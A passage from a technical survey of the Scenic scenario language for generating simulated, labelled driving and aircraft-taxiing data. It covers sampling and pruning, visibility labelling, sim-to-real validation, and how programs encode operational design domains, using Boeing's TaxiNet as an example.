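**Containment.** Suppose an object's centre is uniform over a region R, and the whole object must lie within a region C. Scenic calculates a minimum radius, which is at most the distance from the object's centre to the nearest edge of its bounding box. It removes a border of this width from C and draws the centre only from the part of R that lies within the remaining area. An object centred in the border or outside C would extend outside C, so this excludes no acceptable position.

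For a car 2 metres wide, the minimum radius is 1 metre, so on a road 8 metres wide Scenic draws the centre from a strip 6 metres wide. If the car is parallel to the road, every point in the strip is acceptable, and pruning raises the acceptance rate from 75% to 100%. If the car is 4.5 metres long and at an angle of 10 degrees to the road, its centre must be at least about 1.38 metres from each edge, so the acceptable strip is about 5.25 metres wide. Pruning raises the acceptance rate from 66% to 87%, and the usual check rejects the other draws. If the car model is random, the minimum radius has to be small enough for the narrowest model, so pruning removes fewer of the unacceptable positions for a wide one.

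Orientation-based pruning applies when a program limits both the distance between two objects and the difference between their directions. Scenic divides the road map into polygons, each with a constant traffic direction. For example, a program may require an oncoming car within 40 metres of the first car. For each polygon, Scenic then finds all the polygons with a suitable opposite direction and keeps only the points of the original polygon that are within 40 metres of one of them. This removes no valid position for the first car, because in any acceptable scene the second car is in one of those polygons and at most 40 metres away. If a one-way street has no opposing lane within 40 metres, Scenic removes the whole street. If the cars may deviate from the traffic direction, Scenic widens the range of suitable directions to allow for this.

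Scenic can also rule out positions where a group of objects is too wide for the road. In the program for bumper-to-bumper traffic, the lanes to the left and right of the camera car are each offset by 3.5 metres, so the group is at least 7 metres wide and can't fit inside a road polygon only 6 metres wide. Part of the group may still stand in that polygon if the rest stands in a neighbouring one. Scenic therefore keeps the points that are within the maximum distance between group members of another polygon, and removes the rest. This removes no valid positions, because any object in the narrow polygon needs another member of the group outside it, within that distance.

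**Reachability pruning** applies to programs with moving objects. If a car must enter an intersection within 10 seconds and can't exceed 15 metres per second, it must start within 150 metres of the intersection. On a straight 1,000-metre road leading to the intersection, pruning removes 85% of the starting positions. If the car must stay on the road, Scenic can measure distance along the road, which gives a tighter limit on curved routes. Reachability pruning can save much more time than pruning a still scene, because Scenic may otherwise run most of a simulation before discarding it because the car didn't reach the intersection in time.

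Fremont and colleagues describe all four methods, but the documentation of Scenic's current pruning module lists only containment and orientation, so the module may not apply the other two automatically.

Since pruning depends on patterns in the code, equivalent programs can run at different speeds. Containment pruning applies to an object placed uniformly at random in a region, as with `on road`. A programmer could instead draw two coordinates with `Range` and require the car to be on the road, but if roads cover 10% of the map, at least nine out of ten draws would then fail. Fremont and colleagues also add the specifier `visible` to some cars that a built-in requirement already forces to be visible, because it guides the sampler towards suitable positions.

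### Measured speed

Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred draws per scene, which took a few seconds. Pruning reduced the number of draws by a factor of 3 or more in some cases. At three seconds per scene, 1,000 scenes take 50 minutes on one machine, which is practical for most experiments. Several machines can share the work because the scenes are independent.

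These figures come from programs that the researchers wrote, and part of the speed comes from good program design. The bumper-to-bumper program, for example, positions each car relative to another, with a gap of 1 to 3 metres, so most arrangements are already sensible when Scenic checks them.

The speed-up of 10 to 1,000 times that Vin and colleagues found for exact shapes comes from checking each draw faster, not from needing fewer draws, so it won't be enough if only one draw in a million is acceptable.

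### Tight constraints in three dimensions

A third dimension makes low acceptance rates more likely. Suppose a constraint restricts each object to half of its possible range along every axis. One object then satisfies the constraint in 1 of 4 draws in two dimensions and 1 of 8 in three. Five independent objects all satisfy it in 1 of 1,024 draws in two dimensions and 1 of 32,768 in three.

*ProbRobScene* (2020), a scenario language for robots that handle objects, avoids most of these rejections. It first computes the region that satisfies all the geometric constraints on an object, then samples directly from that region. The regions are convex polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces and no dents. If a cup must stand on a table and to the left of a plate, the sampler can exclude the part of the table that is not to the left of the plate before it chooses a point. Scenic's containment pruning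 works similarly but handles fewer kinds of constraint.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling draws a whole new scene after every failure, whereas Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from an acceptable scene and changes it slightly, for example by moving one car half a metre. If the new scene satisfies the requirements, the method accepts it with a probability that depends on the densities of the two scenes. Otherwise it keeps the old scene and tries another change. Over a long run, the scenes follow the desired distribution.

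This can work when acceptable scenes are rare but close together, because a small change to a good scene often produces another good one. Road maps are harder because small steps can't move a car from one street to another if every position in between is inside a building. The method then also needs larger jumps, and most of those fail. Consecutive scenes also resemble each other, so 1,000 of them may contain much less variety than 1,000 independent draws. Fremont and colleagues left the question of whether the method could be effective for Scenic to future work.

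### Control improvisation

Control improvisation is a general theory of constructing random generators that meet stated guarantees. It combines hard and soft constraints with a requirement that outputs be sufficiently random, which in its basic form sets a maximum probability for any single output.

For example, suppose 100 scenes satisfy the hard constraints and 20 also satisfy the soft one. An engineer wants the soft constraint to hold 90% of the time and no scene to have a probability above 5%. A generator can give each of the 20 scenes a probability of 4.5% and divide the remaining 10% among the other 80. If only ten scenes satisfied the soft constraint, their combined probability could not exceed 50%, so no generator could meet both requirements.

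The theory can therefore show that a set of demands is impossible, which rejection sampling can't do. Fremont and colleagues describe scene generation as an extension of control improvisation, in which the program's random choices specify the desired randomness in more detail. Scenic itself still uses rejection sampling. Counting acceptable scenes is easy in this example but harder on a real map, where positions are continuous and their constraints involve complicated shapes.

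### Metaheuristic search

Search can be more effective than sampling when an author needs only one scene that satisfies many conditions. *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* (Babikian, Semeráth and Varró, 2023) describes scenes by relations between vehicles, such as "A is ahead of B", "A is close to B" and "A can see B". For most relations, the program calculates a number that measures how far a candidate scene is from satisfying the relation. If a car should be 10 to 20 metres away but is 26 metres away, the number is 6. A genetic algorithm then combines and alters the best candidates until all the numbers reach zero.

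Rejection sampling doesn't use the information in these numbers. Scenic treats a car that misses its required position by 10 centimetres the same as one that misses by a kilometre, whereas the search can keep the near miss and improve it. The specification language used with the search also detects some contradictions before the search begins, such as a requirement that one car be both to the right of another and not to its right.

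Babikian and colleagues compared their method with three ways of writing the same specifications in Scenic. They used three maps: a small town from CARLA, a test track in Hungary and part of the road network of Budapest. For each map and each number of vehicles, they created ten specifications and ran each method ten times per specification, with a ten-minute limit per run.

With two vehicles, the three Scenic versions were up to 13, 19 and 141 times faster than the search, and often took only 1 to 10 milliseconds. With three vehicles, they were at most 2.7 times faster, apart from one version that was 122 times faster on the CARLA map. But the search succeeded more often in every case. The difference was largest with four vehicles, where Scenic found almost no solutions while the search succeeded in 56% to 75% of runs, depending on the map. The search's median time for a successful run ranged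 from 29 seconds in Budapest to 233 seconds on the test track.

Given two hours per run on the test track, the most scalable version of the search handled seven vehicles, but only 16% of those runs succeeded.

The specifications in this experiment were unusually strict. Each one listed every relation in the experiment's vocabulary that held between any two vehicles in a scene generated by Scenic. Few people would write a scenario program that way. Some of the relations also formed cycles, such as A's position depending on B's and B's on A's, which Scenic's specifiers can't express. The Scenic programs therefore omitted some relations, though as few as possible, and these were checked afterwards, so Scenic could satisfy them only by chance. The results show that rejection sampling struggles with dense networks of relations, even among four cars. Scenic can still generate ordinary scenes with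 more vehicles, as the traffic-jam program shows.

Scenic draws a scene with the probability that the program assigns to it, whereas the search stops at the first solution it finds, which depends on the initial candidates and how the algorithm alters them. Scenes found by the search can help expose failures or recreate a particular arrangement, but a detector's accuracy on them does not estimate its accuracy over the distribution that a scenario program defines.

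## How a sampled scene becomes a labelled image

A simulator must turn the values of a sampled scene into an image, and the label must describe what that image really shows.

### Connecting Scenic to a simulator

Fremont and colleagues name two pieces of code that a new simulator needs. One is the simulator library, which declares the object types, the map and the conditions that an author can set. The other is a translation layer, which converts a scene into the simulator's own commands. Once Scenic has sampled a scene, an image comes about as follows:

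1. The translation layer sets the weather and time, creates each object at its sampled position, and puts the camera at the ego car.
2. The simulator renders the image.
3. The simulator or the translation layer computes the labels from the same positions and saves them with the image.

If the objects move, the translation layer also reads their new positions back after every time step, because Scenic leaves the physics to the simulator.

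A common way to compute a box label is to project the eight corners of the car's three-dimensional bounding box onto the image and draw the smallest rectangle around them. In a simple camera model, a point X metres to the right of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead of the camera appears f × X/Z pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide spans about 129 pixels at 14 metres and 64 pixels at 28 metres. Errors in the car's assumed size cause errors in the label. If the calculation assumes a car 20 centimetres wider than the one in the image, the box at 14 metres is about 14 pixels too wide.

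### Closed and open simulators

Grand Theft Auto V is closed-source and has no format for describing scenes, so Fremont and colleagues wrote a plugin that calls the game's internal functions to create cars and set the camera, clock and weather. Their library offers 13 car models and 14 kinds of weather, and users can choose a car's overall colour but not its shape. The researchers resized the game's images from 1920 by 1200 pixels to 1248 by 384 for their detector. If this scales the whole frame, widths shrink to 65% and heights to 32%, so the boxes in the labels need the same scaling.

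Open simulators such as CARLA are easier to connect because they have a documented programming interface and their maps come in standard formats. Scenic can read the roads directly from such a map, whereas the GTA V roads had to be extracted from a picture. Scenic's *Supported Simulators* also lists interfaces to the driving simulator LGSVL, the robotics simulator Webots, and the flight simulator X-Plane, which researchers used to test a system for taxiing aircraft.

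A driving program doesn't have to be tied to one simulator. If it loads the general driving library, it can use cars, pedestrians, lanes and simple behaviours that every supported driving simulator provides. Scenic's documentation includes a program in which a badly parked car pulls into the road, and the same file runs in CARLA, LGSVL and a small built-in simulator. The user picks the simulator on the command line. The built-in one draws only top-down views, but these are enough to find layout mistakes before installing a larger simulator. To use features that only one simulator has, an author loads that simulator's library.

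The same layout produces different images in different simulators because car shapes, surfaces and light differ, so a detector may score differently on the same program in two simulators. Scenic's map also has to match the simulator's world. For LGSVL, the user gives Scenic a road map file and separately names the virtual world that LGSVL should load. If the two didn't match, Scenic would put cars on roads that don't exist in the simulator.

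### Hidden objects and wrong labels

Projecting a car's bounding box into the image gives a rectangle even if a bus hides the car. A detector trained on such labels learns to report cars it can't see, and a detector tested on them loses recall for missing hidden cars. Correct labelling therefore requires determining whether the camera can see each object.

Scenic 2 decided whether an object was visible by checking only the corners of its bounding box. It could therefore count hidden cars as visible, or count a long truck right in front of the camera as invisible if the truck filled the view and all its corners lay outside. Vin and colleagues report that users had to remove the resulting bad images by hand.

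Their own example for Scenic 3 is an intersection where buildings block the view of a crossing car. They wanted image sequences, each frame labelled with whether the car is visible, in which the car stays hidden until it is close. One line states this:

```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

In the simulation shown, the car is still hidden after 2 seconds, visible at 2.5 and 4 seconds, and out of sight again at 4.5. Scenic 2 would have labelled the car as visible in the 2-second image.

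Scenic 3 checks whether a target object is visible by casting rays, which are imaginary straight lines from the viewer. According to Scenic's documentation, it first works out the range of directions in which a ray could hit the target and keeps the part within the field of view. It casts rays in those directions and discards the ones that miss. It then discards every ray that hits another object before reaching the target. The target is visible if at least one ray remains.

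Scenic can miss a small object that falls between two rays. Scenic's *Visibility System* defines ray density as the number of rays per degree in one dimension. With a density of 5, rays are 0.2 degrees apart, which is about 17 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, so Scenic could treat a pole 10 centimetres wide as invisible at that distance. Doubling the density halves the gap but quadruples the number of rays. Users can also set the number of rays directly, for example to 1920 by 1080 to match a full HD camera. The checks can be very slow for an object that is in the field of view but completely hidden.

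These misses affect the images as well as the labels. If a program requires a car to be visible, Scenic rejects some scenes in which only a sliver of it shows, making such scenes rarer. If the program requires the car to be hidden, Scenic accepts a few scenes in which a sliver shows. A car counts as visible if a single ray hits it, even if only its wing mirror shows. An author who wants at least a fifth of the car in view needs a different measure, such as the number of pixels the simulator assigns to the car.

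Scenic checks visibility by casting rays, which can be blocked only by objects defined in the program, such as the buildings at Vin and colleagues' intersection. A building that exists only in the simulator's map does not block a ray, so Scenic 3 can mark a car behind it as visible. In a city map with many such buildings, labels taken from the rendered pixels are more reliable.

Phrases like `visible curb` are even less strict. They refer to the visible region, the volume that a sensor would cover if nothing blocked its view. The badly parked car program may therefore pick a point on the "visible" curb that lies behind another object, and only the later check on the car itself can reject the scene.

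The shape of this region depends on the sensor. A camera has limited horizontal and vertical view angles, so its region widens with distance like a pyramid. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, often scans a full circle. In Scenic, a horizontal angle of 360 degrees with a smaller vertical angle gives a sphere with a cone cut out above the sensor and another below. A lidar 2 metres above the road with a vertical angle of 30 degrees, centred on the horizon, first reaches the ground 7.5 metres away. A box closer than that may be invisible to the lidar but visible to a camera pointing downward, so the two sensors need separate labels for the same scene.

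### What the program does not control

Scenic describes geometry and leaves the details of rendering to the simulator. A user can randomize any setting the simulator exposes, which may include surface textures, but can't change the rest. For example, ten thousand GTA V images with one car each would show each of the same 13 car shapes about 770 times, however varied the positions. Blur, lens flare and sensor noise appear only if the simulator models them.

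A setting may not have the effect its name suggests. Suppose rain runs from 0 to 100% but the simulator renders no drops below 25%. If a program samples the value uniformly, a quarter of the supposedly rainy images are dry. A detector with a recall of 90% in dry weather and 70% in visible rain would then have a recall of 75% on the "rain" set. Scenic can't detect this fault, because the value in the scene matches the program's specification. Rendering one fixed scene at several rain settings and comparing the images reveals it. *Scenic for ROS*, a presentation at the robotics developer conference ROSCon, lists saving and replaying scenes among the language's features, and these make such comparisons easy.

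Generative renderers can produce more realistic images from the same layouts. They are neural networks, trained on real video, that generate new frames from a structured description, such as vehicle boxes, lane lines and a depth value for each pixel. Some driving world models, which predict how a traffic scene will continue, accept such layouts. A scenario program can supply the layout, and the network fills in the surfaces, light and weather that a graphics engine renders poorly.

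The labels still come from the layout, so they can be wrong if a generative network draws the scene differently. A graphics engine normally draws every object it receives, but a generative network may leave out a distant car, add one at the curb or shift a pedestrian by half a metre, all without an error message. One test is to run a detector trained on real images over the generated ones and compare its boxes with the layout. The detector makes mistakes too, so its score on real images is the baseline. If it finds 80% of the cars in real images but only 72% of those in the layouts, the network may have failed to draw about one car in ten, or it may have drawn them all in a way that confuses the detector. People have to look at a sample of the missed cars to tell which. For video, they also need to check that each car stays the same car from frame to frame.

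### Checking simulated failures against reality

A failure in simulation may come from the renderer and never occur on a road. To check whether simulated failures carry over to a real car, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, rebuilt simulated scenes on a test track in California. Their Scenic program described a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing in front of a right-turning car, and it varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they stopped. In 2% of 1,294 simulated tests, the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The team chose seven cases and ran them 23 times with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. The two cases that had been unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including one collision, in which the car's software had failed to detect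 the dummy for at least a second. The five safe cases stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs, and the other was a near miss at 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 in simulation. The runs were too few to give precise rates, but they suggest that simulation can pick out cases worth trying on a track. The researchers list coarser lidar data and synthetic images among the possible reasons for the differences. Setting up the track tests took eight people half a day.

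Searching existing recordings is cheaper. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for this. Given a program that describes a situation in which a detector fails, the algorithm searches a labelled dataset for real images of that situation, so that engineers can run the detector on them. A label matches if the program could have generated it, meaning that its probability density under the program is greater than zero. The image may contain additional objects, but each object in the program must correspond to a different one in the label.

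To test a match, the algorithm assigns objects in the label to objects in the program, then checks one property at a time, in order of dependency. For a car placed ahead of the ego car, it first checks whether the ego car's recorded position lies on a road. If so, it substitutes that position into the program and checks the ego car's direction, then the other car. Each check uses an SMT solver, a tool that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The solver is necessary because some values in the program appear in no label. For example, if a program places two cars relative to a random spot on the curb, the solver must determine whether any single spot is consistent with both positions. The algorithm checks the program's requirements last. If any check fails, it tries another assignment.

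Whether a scene matches does not depend on how likely it is. A normally distributed distance has a positive density at every value, so it excludes nothing, and a selective query should use ranges with fixed ends instead. The relative frequencies of the matching images also come from the dataset, not the program.

Kim and colleagues tried five scenarios on 700 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, none with more than four objects. Three people searched the same images and all agreed on 49 matches. The algorithm found all 49 and 20 more. Twelve of the 20 were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight were wrong because of errors in the dataset, such as a label that put a pedestrian in an intersection when the image showed them on the sidewalk. For one scenario, a car cutting in from the right, neither the people nor the algorithm found a match, so engineers would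 know to collect such images next.

The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario and more than an hour for all five. A person needed about an hour on average, so at this size the algorithm reduced human labour but was no faster.

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to video. In one of its programs, a car follows its lane until a stationary car ahead is closer than a random threshold between 1 and 15 metres, then changes lanes. The algorithm converts each object's behaviour into a state machine, a diagram of possible actions and the conditions for switching between them. At every time step, it works out which actions the program allows and removes those that disagree with the labels. The program allows only lane following when the stationary car is 20 metres ahead, but it allows either action at 10 metres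 because the threshold could be higher or lower. The recording matches if every object has at least one action left at every step of a stretch of a chosen length.

On 20 nuScenes clips, five for each of four scenarios, the algorithm judged 16 correctly. GPT-4o judged 12 correctly and Claude 3.5 judged 9, working from the images and an English description. The algorithm took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for GPT-4o and 6 for Claude. The comparison favours the algorithm because it received positions, lanes and predicted behaviours as labels, while the two models had to identify the objects and work these out from the images. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The algorithm's four errors came from wrong behaviour labels, including one that switched from a left turn to a right turn while the car was turning left.

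Query time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the recording but exponentially with the number of objects. When the program and the recording each contain eight objects, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to match them, and such queries hit the ten-second limit. Busy streets are hard even for small programs, because two cars in a program can be matched to 30 recorded cars in 870 ways, and four cars in 657,720. Both papers evaluated only the search and did not run a detector on the recordings they found.

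## How a program states the operating domain

Engineers normally write an operating domain as a list of attributes, such as road type, weather and time of day, with the permitted values of each. A scenario program can cover the same conditions, but its author also has to decide how they combine and how often each one occurs.

### Domain standards

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, contains the usual definition of an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to operate. These conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

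ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the first edition of the standard ISO 34503, specifies how to arrange the attributes in a hierarchy and use them to write a domain description. It drew on a British specification, PAS 1883, which divides the attributes into scenery, environment and dynamic elements such as other vehicles. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), the current edition of PAS 1883, is now a guide to using the ISO standard.

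ASAM, a non-profit association that sets standards for vehicle development and testing, publishes OpenODD, a machine-readable format for describing operating domains (ASAM, 2025). The current version, 1.0.0, dates from April 2025. A description consists of a taxonomy and rules that include or exclude conditions. Engineers can write it in YAML (a simple text format), a spreadsheet, or the scenario language OpenSCENARIO DSL.

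In an earlier concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM calls for every attribute in the taxonomy to be either inside or outside the domain. ASAM also accepts that no taxonomy can list every feature of the real world. It distinguishes the design domain from the operational domain, which is the conditions the vehicle actually encounters. If snow begins to fall and the design domain excludes it, the vehicle has left that domain and needs a safe fallback manoeuvre.

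In road vehicles, the operating domain applies to a whole driving feature. Aircraft engineers can also define a domain for each machine-learning subsystem, as *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) explains, so a camera network may have a narrower domain than its aircraft.

### What an attribute list leaves out

A list of permitted elements might include single-lane roads, T-junctions and passenger cars. A car 50 metres away on an open road fits this description, and so does a car that emerges from behind a wall 8 metres ahead. The second is much harder for a detector because of the geometry, which the list doesn't describe.

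A list also treats attributes separately unless its author adds rules that connect them. Without such rules, a list that permits clear skies and heavy rain also permits both at once. A rule can exclude that combination, but inclusion and exclusion rules can't specify that fog is more common at dawn than at noon.

A list also doesn't give frequencies. Rain is inside the domain whether it falls on 1% of journeys or 40%. ASAM's concept paper mentions that data scientists will want to calculate exposure, meaning how often a vehicle meets a given condition, so that they can weight test results.

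### The TaxiNet program

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network looks at images from a camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, described its normal operating conditions in a short Scenic program. In current syntax, and without the line that loads the library for the X-Plane flight simulator, it looks like this:

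```
param zulu_time = (Range(6, 18) + 8) * 60 * 60

clouds_and_rain = Discrete({
    (Uniform(0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), 0): 2,
    (Uniform(3, 4, 5), Range(0.25, 1)): 1
})
param cloud_type = clouds_and_rain[0]
param rain_percent = clouds_and_rain[1]

ego = new Plane at (Range(-8, 8), Range(0, 2000)),
    facing Range(-30, 30) deg
```

The first line draws a local time between 6 am and 6 pm, adds eight hours to get Greenwich time, and converts the result to seconds. It assumes that the aircraft taxis only during approximate daylight hours, and equally often in each of them. The program doesn't set a date, although the sun at 5 pm is much lower in December than in June. ASCS's *ODD*, a data model based on PAS 1883, has an attribute for the sun's elevation in degrees, which describes the light more directly than the time of day does.

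`Discrete` then chooses between two combinations of clouds and rain, with weights of 2 and 1. Two thirds of the scenes are dry, with X-Plane's six cloud types equally likely. In the other third, the amount of rain is uniform between 25% and 100%, and the clouds are type 3, 4 or 5, the only types compatible with rain. The two `param` lines below pass the chosen values to the simulator.

These weights also determine how common each cloud type is. Types 0 to 2 each have a probability of 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9. Types 3 to 5 each have the same 1/9 from dry scenes plus 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 from rainy ones, for a total of 2/9. Rain clouds (types 3 to 5) therefore appear in two thirds of all scenes, although that figure doesn't appear in the code. If the program drew clouds and rain independently with the same overall frequencies, one scene in nine would have rain without rain clouds.

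Fremont and colleagues set the lower limit at 25% because X-Plane seemed to draw rain only from about that value upward. This avoided dry images labeled "rain", but it also left light rain out of the program.

The last statement places the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway, and at an angle of up to 30 degrees. The X-Plane interface aligns Scenic's coordinates with the runway, so an angle of 0 means straight ahead. The researchers chose these ranges so that the aircraft starts on the runway, stays on it throughout the simulation if the steering works, and can always reach the centreline within 10 seconds.

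The three values are independent, so an aircraft 8 metres to the left is as likely to point further left as back toward the centre. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but a uniform draw over 16 metres starts it outside that band in about 81% of scenes. This distribution is sensible for testing whether the system can recover, but it would be unrepresentative of everyday taxiing.

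### One domain, different failure rates

A domain standard fixes only the set of possible scenes, so two programs can cover the same domain with different probabilities. The TaxiNet researchers changed only the probabilities when they wrote a version of the program for retraining the network. It still starts the aircraft anywhere between 0 and 2,000 metres along the runway, but with different probabilities:

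| Distance along the runway | Original program | Retraining program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 400 m | 20% | 35% |
| 400 to 1,200 m | 40% | 10% |
| 1,200 to 1,600 m | 20% | 50% |
| 1,600 to 2,000 m | 20% | 5% |

The new weights produce more images of the two stretches where the network performed badly. An attribute list would be identical for both programs.

A change like this can greatly alter a failure rate. Suppose a system fails in 2% of dry scenes and 20% of rainy ones. If a program makes a third of its scenes rainy, the overall failure rate is 2/3 × 2% + 1/3 × 20% = 8%. If another program covers the same domain but makes 5% of its scenes rainy, the same system's failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%.

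*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a similar example with a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated that figure by weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs by this ratio.

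Weighting works only for conditions that the tester has recorded and tested often enough. If a program makes one scene in 1,000 rainy, rain is formally inside its domain, but a test of 500 scenes has a 61% chance of containing no rain. Weighting also can't correct the mix within a condition. A failure rate measured in rain of 25% to 100% intensity may overestimate the rate at an airport where most rain is light.

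### Assumptions outside the program text

The simulator's map defines part of the operating domain. Another runway crosses the TaxiNet runway at about 1,450 metres and interrupts its painted lines. The program doesn't specify this crossing, but its scenes include it because the aircraft can start anywhere in the first 2,000 metres. With a map of a single-runway airport, the same code would define a domain without crossings.

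The available objects also limit the domain. Scenic's interface to GTA V lists 14 vehicle models, but the bus has a default weight of 0. A program that specifies only cars on a road therefore never produces a bus.

Library defaults fill in whatever the program's author omits. The source code of Scenic's GTA V library draws the time uniformly from all 24 hours, so half the scenes fall between 6 pm and 6 am. It also gives each kind of weather a fixed probability, including 20% for extra sunny weather, 5% for ordinary rain, and 5% for the four kinds of snowy weather combined. Precision measured on images from the three-line program with two cars on a road therefore depends on these numbers, even though none of them appear in the program.

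For CARLA, Scenic by default samples the weather uniformly from the simulator's presets and the car model uniformly from a list. If a new version adds several rainy presets, rain becomes more common even if the program is unchanged. To keep the domain stable, an author has to set the weather explicitly or record the versions of the library and simulator.

A default setting can also shrink the domain by causing scenes to be discarded. In the GTA V library, a car's view extends only 30 metres by default, and Scenic discards scenes in which the camera car can't see the other cars. One of Fremont and colleagues' example programs places an oncoming car 20 to 40 metres ahead. With the default setting, a car of average length is entirely out of view once its centre is more than about 32 metres away. The accepted scenes therefore leave out most of the distances between 30 and 40 metres, and a detector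 that misses cars at 38 metres would pass the test. Setting `visibleDistance` to 60, as the researchers did for a program with a line of cars, avoids the problem.

### Where the probabilities come from

In their main paper on Scenic, Fremont and colleagues suggest using a program to specify the distribution of environments in which a system should work correctly with high probability. When a program is used this way, its probabilities must come from a source outside it.

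Published statistics are one source for a program's probabilities. Scenic's default car colours for GTA V start from the frequencies of nine colours in a 2012 DuPont survey, and the library adds small random variations. The survey is old, but anyone can look up the figures and replace them. The library also weights all car models equally, which is convenient but doesn't reflect the cars on any real road.

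Recordings can supply figures that nobody publishes, such as the distance between two cars in traffic, but they reflect where and when the recording vehicles drove and may include conditions outside the design domain. Suppose 9% of an airport's taxi runs take place in rain and 10% in snow. If the design domain excludes snow, 90 of every 100 runs remain and 9 of those are rainy, so the program should make 10% of its scenes rainy.

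Where there are no data, experts have to estimate, and they can usually say more about limits than about frequencies. A pilot may know how far an aircraft can stray from the centreline before someone takes over, but will find it harder to say how often it is 3 metres off. The one-third share of rain in the TaxiNet program also appears to be an estimate, since the researchers explain the program's ranges but cite no weather records.

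Dependencies between variables are the hardest part to specify. Engineers often represent them with a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of the variables it depends on. If a variable depends on five others with four values each, its table needs 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 rows. Wiesbrock considers such tables unmanageable for a complete operating domain. He proposes specifying only the overall frequency of each value and describing the dependencies as functions. Algorithms then calculate the full network. He demonstrates this method on a model for automatic trains.

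The overall frequencies of weather conditions don't determine how often the conditions occur together. In the TaxiNet program, rain has a probability of 1/3 and rain clouds have a probability of 2/3. From these figures alone, the probability of having both could be anything from 0 to 1/3. It would be 2/9 if the two were independent, but it is 1/3 in the program because rain falls only from rain clouds. Each possibility is a coupling, a joint distribution that preserves the separate frequencies. Wiesbrock's algorithms use optimal transport, which assigns a penalty to each combination and finds the coupling with the lowest average penalty. If rain without rain clouds has a high penalty, the method puts all the rain under rain clouds.

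An engineer can check a program's probabilities by sampling 10,000 scenes without rendering them and counting how often each condition occurs. The counts may differ from what the program's author expected because they include the effects of defaults and discarded scenes. The engineer can then compare the counts with recorded drives. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2024) describes a method that uses logical formulas to classify recorded drives by their features. The method measures how often each combination of features occurs and identifies missing combinations.

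Such comparisons reveal large errors more easily than small ones. If 180 of 2,000 recorded taxi runs (9%) took place in rain, a program that puts rain in 33% of its scenes doesn't match them. It is harder to tell whether 12% would be wrong, because the 180 runs may come from only a dozen wet days, and another year could have had more wet days.

### Turning a domain description into a program

OpenODD makes translation easier because software can read the description, and because OpenSCENARIO DSL can express both domains and scenarios. But a translator still has to add a distribution for every permitted range. Even the rules that exclude combinations can have unexpected effects. For example, someone might translate the rule "no rain without rain clouds" into a requirement:

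```
cloud = Uniform(0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)
rain = Discrete({0: 2, Range(0.25, 1): 1})
require rain == 0 or cloud >= 3
```

This program can produce exactly the same weather as the TaxiNet program and also gives rain a weight of 1 against 2, but only 20% of its scenes are rainy. The requirement rejects half of the rainy draws, because half of the cloud types don't go with rain, and keeps all the dry ones. Of all draws, 2/3 are dry and accepted and 1/6 are rainy and accepted, so the rainy share of the scenes is (1/6) / (5/6) = 1/5. The TaxiNet program avoids this by first choosing between rain and no rain and then drawing a suitable cloud type.

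A domain description can also be used to check a program written independently of it. Software can compare each sampled scene with the description's rules and report any that fall outside the domain. This doesn't reveal parts of the domain that the program never reaches. For example, the TaxiNet program leaves out rain below 25%, but every scene it generates would satisfy a description that permits any amount of rain. Finding such gaps requires checking that the program can produce each condition the description permits.

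### Learning the domain from simulations

The domain that engineers write down may differ from the conditions in which the system really works. A vehicle also has to notice when it leaves its domain, and ISO 34503 doesn't cover how to monitor the attributes. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, address both problems by learning a runtime monitor, software that observes the system in operation and raises an alert when conditions become unsafe. Their example is TaxiNet, and they use the program above to generate the training data:

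1. They ran 500 simulations and checked at each time step whether the aircraft met a specification. It had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and then stay there.
2. They kept only information that an aircraft could observe reliably, such as the time of day and the weather. They left out the camera images, because the monitor is supposed to detect when the camera network can't be trusted.
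3. They divided the recordings into short segments and labelled each one by what happened afterwards. The label was "safe" if the aircraft met the specification in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps after the segment. This gives the monitor time to warn before the aircraft strays.
4. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the observed values, to predict the labels. They weighted the errors so that the tree would raise too many alarms rather than miss dangerous situations.

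The tree has to generalize from few examples. Even a coarse division of time, clouds, rain, starting position and skid marks gives 6,144 combinations, far more than 500 simulations can cover. People can read a small decision tree and judge whether its conditions make sense.

The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised most of its alerts between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. It raised far fewer under heavy afternoon cloud, which hides the shadow. The learned domain excluded clear afternoons, although the program included them.

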